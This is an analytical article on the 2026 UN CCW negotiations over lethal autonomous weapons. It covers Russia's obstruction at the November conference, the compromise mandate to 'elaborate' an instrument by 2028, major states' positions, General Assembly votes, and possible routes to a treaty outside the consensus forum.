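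The chair opened the final session on 31 August by reminding delegates that they had to produce a set of elements, "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations transcript. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. On 4 September the group adopted its report by consensus, after deleting a lot of wording that most delegations wanted. Norway and France said a few days later that the deletions included the limits on a weapon changing its own mission, although Turkey was still explaining its reading of that clause on the final day.

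The experts recommended that the November conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, what the group should do next. This left the main dispute unresolved. Brazil spoke for 47 states that wanted to negotiate, and Algeria made a similar statement for the African parties. Ireland's delegate said the two groups together made up a majority of the CCW's members.

At the preparatory meeting of 7–9 September, supporters of a treaty tried to rule out another round of discussions that stopped short of negotiation. Panama proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if the conference merely renewed the old mandate. The ICRC's delegate declared that mandate "finished, concluded, finalised and done". Russia promised to be constructive but wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions", according to the United Nations transcript.

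### The conference of 16–21 November 2026

The conference stalled on its first morning. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reported that Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. IBTimes UK, citing the German news agency DPA, reported more narrowly that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand, but the conference needed consensus even to adopt its agenda, so the formal meeting stopped before noon.

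The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, began closed consultations and still had no solution six hours later. Russia's delegate accused the European Union of making politically motivated statements. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

Delegates kept the talks going by meeting informally, but the conference never reviewed how states were implementing the existing protocols, which Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted. Egypt has signed the convention but not ratified it, and on the last day its delegation shouted at the president to protest the exclusion of non-members from the negotiations, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian.

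The delegates had three proposed timetables: the seven states wanted a protocol in one year, the committee chair wanted one in two years, and Washington wanted a non-binding instrument in five. France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding measures, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. On Thursday, Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

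Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, only a few words were still in dispute by Friday night. Thöni said some delegations would not accept "negotiate", so the conference used a verb that Yeni Şafak translates as "develop" and Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives as "elaborate". Both could be translations of the French *élaborer*. Delegates announced the deal before five on Saturday morning.

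The result was slightly more than the "nothing burger" that campaigners called it in a KPBS report. The United States had asked for five years and a non-binding result, and got two years with the legal form left open. Russia had asked for a discussion forum and accepted a group that must produce an instrument. But the supporters of a treaty gave up more. They lost the word "negotiate", the one-year deadline and any promise that the rules would be binding. One diplomat from their side told Cyprus Mail that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

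Diplomats who took part told The Guardian that the Russians had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept. If they are right, the two governments pose different problems for 2028. The United States may concede on wording in return for a weaker legal form. It is less clear what the other delegations could offer Russia.

### What states must do by 2028

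"Elaborate" commits states to work on a text but not to finish one. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. The CCW's 2021 mandate used the same verb and led to ten days of meetings. But that mandate concerned only "possible measures", while the new one concerns an instrument, so a delegation that only wants to exchange views will find it harder to say that it is carrying out the mandate.

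"By consensus" extends each party's veto to single clauses and to the recommendation about the instrument's legal form.

The phrase "without prejudging its nature" comes from the 2023 mandate, which did not require the experts to choose between a treaty and guidelines. According to A News, the November decision also leaves the choice open but requires the group to make a recommendation on it, including whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Nakamitsu said the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

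Deciding only at the end whether the text will be binding puts treaty supporters at a disadvantage. A government that opposes a treaty can insist on weak wording because the text might become binding, then refuse to make it binding anyway. The supporters would then have weak wording and no treaty. They could protect themselves by conceding on the wording only in return for agreement on the text's legal form, or by putting the strictest rules in a separate part of the text.

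Several decisions have to go their way:

1. The expert group must agree on a text.
2. It must recommend a protocol, a political declaration or a combination of the two.
3. The CCW's parties must adopt the result by consensus. They needn't wait for the next review conference, due in about 2031, because they can do it at an annual meeting.
4. If the result is a protocol, 20 states must accept it. It then enters into force six months later.

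If the group misses its deadline, an extension will also need consensus. Treaty supporters could therefore veto it too, although Russia might not regard this as much of a threat.

The 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war is an encouraging precedent. In December 2002 the parties told experts to negotiate "an instrument" without specifying that it would be binding, and less than a year later they adopted a protocol. The Guardian overlooked it when it claimed that the CCW had produced no new weapons law in 30 years, a claim Antena 3 repeated. But the protocol deals mainly with clearing up after a war and required no army to give up a weapon. The CCW's failed talks on cluster munitions are a closer match, because they threatened weapons that the large producers wanted to keep.

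### Where China, Britain, France and Germany stand

Press reports conflict about Britain and China, as they do about France and Germany. According to Antena 3's summary of The Guardian, Britain also opposed a binding law, while China was willing to accept a new protocol. The same summary lists the European and NATO states among the protocol's supporters, which is hard to reconcile with its list of opponents.

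China's own statements amount to conditional support. In May 2026 Meng Xiangqing led its delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore. Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons* reports him saying that China opposed the development and use of lethal weapons that lack human control and would support a binding instrument "when conditions are mature". He did not list the conditions. Opposing development goes further than the ban on use that China backed in 2018, but under the narrow definition it proposed that year, neither ban would restrict it much.

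At the September preparatory meeting, China's delegate called for "a mutually acceptable mandate" but did not ask for one to negotiate a treaty. In October, China abstained when a General Assembly committee voted to call for negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China has not led the opposition, and it would probably not want to be the only country blocking a protocol, but it has not publicly pressured Russia or the United States.

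France was the most open of the three European governments to negotiating. Its delegate said in September that the new mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that France would work for whatever mandate could win consensus. Germany looked forward to deepening work on "a meaningful instrument" but mentioned neither negotiations nor legal form. Britain didn't mention a treaty either, and wanted a mandate that built on the report, commanded broad support and preserved the consensus.

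In these statements, none of the three governments opposed binding rules or insisted on them. France and Germany had also signed a joint paper with Brazil, Ireland, Norway and others in November 2025, while Britain submitted its own. France and Germany appear willing to negotiate without a guarantee that the result will be binding, and Britain appears more reserved. All three could accept a treaty that Washington accepted, but it is much less clear that they would join one that Washington boycotted.

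### What the numbers count

Supporters of a treaty can cite several impressive totals, which measure different things.

| Number of states | What they did |
|---|---|
| 130 | Favour a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots |
| About 100 | Backed binding rules within a short time at the November conference, according to Cyprus Mail |
| More than 70 | Said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft |
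| 47 | Joined Brazil's statement in September 2026 |
| 163 | Voted in October 2026 for a resolution calling for negotiations |

A government can favour a treaty in principle without being ready to start negotiations from this draft, and it can vote for a resolution in New York without working for a treaty in Geneva. Some of the states that vote in New York don't belong to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots counts 66 of the 128 CCW parties as ready to negotiate.

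The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first three rows below show the full Assembly's votes. The last shows the vote in its First Committee, which handles disarmament. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's texts in December.

| Year and resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 78/241 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report on states' views |
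| 2024, 79/62 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025, 80/57 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the elements, with a view to negotiations |
| October 2026, First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

Support held almost steady from 2024 while the requests became more demanding. The main change was that the United States, which had voted for the first two resolutions, voted against the next two. Russia opposed all four. In October 2026, Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained. India had voted against the 2023 resolution but did not vote against the 2026 one.

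These resolutions weaken the claim that countries are evenly divided on the subject, though they do not oblige anyone to negotiate. The opposition is small, but it includes two of the countries whose weapons matter most.

### Routes around the veto

Governments that want a treaty can look for one elsewhere, or try a little-used procedure inside the CCW.

| Route | Who can start it | How states adopt the text |
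|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group | All parties, by consensus | By consensus |
| Conference under Article 8 of the CCW | A majority of the parties | In the same way as the CCW itself, which states adopted by consensus |
| General Assembly mandate | A majority of those voting for or against; two-thirds if the Assembly treats the question as important | Under rules the Assembly sets, often two-thirds if consensus fails |
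| Separate conference | Any willing government | Under rules the participants choose; two-thirds is the default in treaty law |

Panama raised Article 8 at the September meeting, referring to an options paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore. Under that article, if a majority of the parties agree to a proposal for a new protocol, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference and invite every state. A majority is 65 of the 128 parties, and 66 say they are ready to negotiate, though some of them might not be willing to provoke Washington and Moscow in this way. The procedure would settle whether to negotiate and let Egypt take part, but a single government could probably still block the final text.

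The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote when consensus fails, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty at a UN conference in March. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States voted in favour and signed the treaty but has never ratified it. A later Assembly mandate led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

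If every government repeated its October vote, a mandate for a treaty would easily pass. It would need 112 votes, two-thirds of the 168 cast for or against, because abstentions don't count. But a government that supports negotiations might not support moving them to another forum. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate, yet it warned in September against taking the subject outside the CCW.

A separate conference has the simplest rules, because the governments that call it can invite whoever accepts its purpose. The Ottawa and Oslo conferences produced the mine and cluster munitions treaties this way. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told The Guardian that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, about as long as the Oslo talks took.

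### Whether to leave the CCW

The main argument for keeping the talks in a consensus forum is that a treaty needs the countries that make the weapons. Singapore's delegate said in September that a binding instrument without the states most capable of developing and operating autonomous weapons would "hardly be considered effective". South Korea and India warned against splitting the rules between forums. Russia said that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, though it had an obvious interest in keeping its veto.

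The record supports this argument, as large military powers seem more willing to accept rules they helped write. The United States, Russia and China have each accepted all five of the CCW's protocols, but none has joined the mine or cluster munitions treaties.

Consensus does not guarantee that the major powers will join, however. A CCW party can spend years weakening a protocol and then decline to join it. Israel, for instance, has never accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons. Supporters of a treaty therefore make concessions to keep the major powers in the drafting, and can only hope that those powers will accept the result. If the concessions leave a protocol that restates existing law, Russia's signature would change very little.

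A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could be stricter, and it might influence countries that didn't join. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced that it would stop producing them, citing weak orders and the political climate. Members of a new treaty could also refuse to export components or to take part in operations that used banned weapons. This would have little effect on Russia while it is at war.

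Several supporters of negotiations have substantial armies or arms industries, so the usual objection that an outside treaty would bind only countries that need no restraint is too sweeping. Pakistan, for example, faces India across a disputed border, though it has also stayed out of both the mine and the cluster munitions treaties. Antena 3 lists Ukraine among the states open to a new protocol, but Ukraine has suspended the mine treaty while it fights Russia. The supporters who would have to give up the most are the least likely to join without their rivals. An outside treaty would probably begin with members that have little need for autonomous weapons that target people, and its value would depend on how many others joined later.

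Preparing to leave can also affect what happens inside the CCW. In 2007 the United States dropped its opposition to CCW negotiations on cluster munitions a few months after Norway had started separate talks. A government risks little by blocking negotiations if failure means no new rules, but it risks more if failure may lead to a strict treaty written by others. However, a rival treaty makes its supporters less willing to compromise. By 2011 they had the Oslo convention and rejected the weaker CCW protocol that Washington wanted.

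The threat is therefore most useful to states that would settle for a moderate protocol if the major powers joined it. This could be a good compromise for a ban on unpredictable weapons, because armies would give up little and wide membership would help establish a standard. The United States and Russia both seem very unlikely to agree by 2028 to ban weapons that target people. States that consider this ban essential will probably have to negotiate it in another forum, and waiting two years gives armies more time to grow dependent on the weapons.

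If supporters left at once, South Africa, South Korea and perhaps Germany might stay behind, and the two sets of talks would compete for the same few diplomats and experts. Supporters could instead draft a stricter text and look for a host country while the expert group works, then judge the group's progress at the end of 2027. A fair test would be whether the group's draft by then contains at least one limit that the United States and Russia did not already accept.
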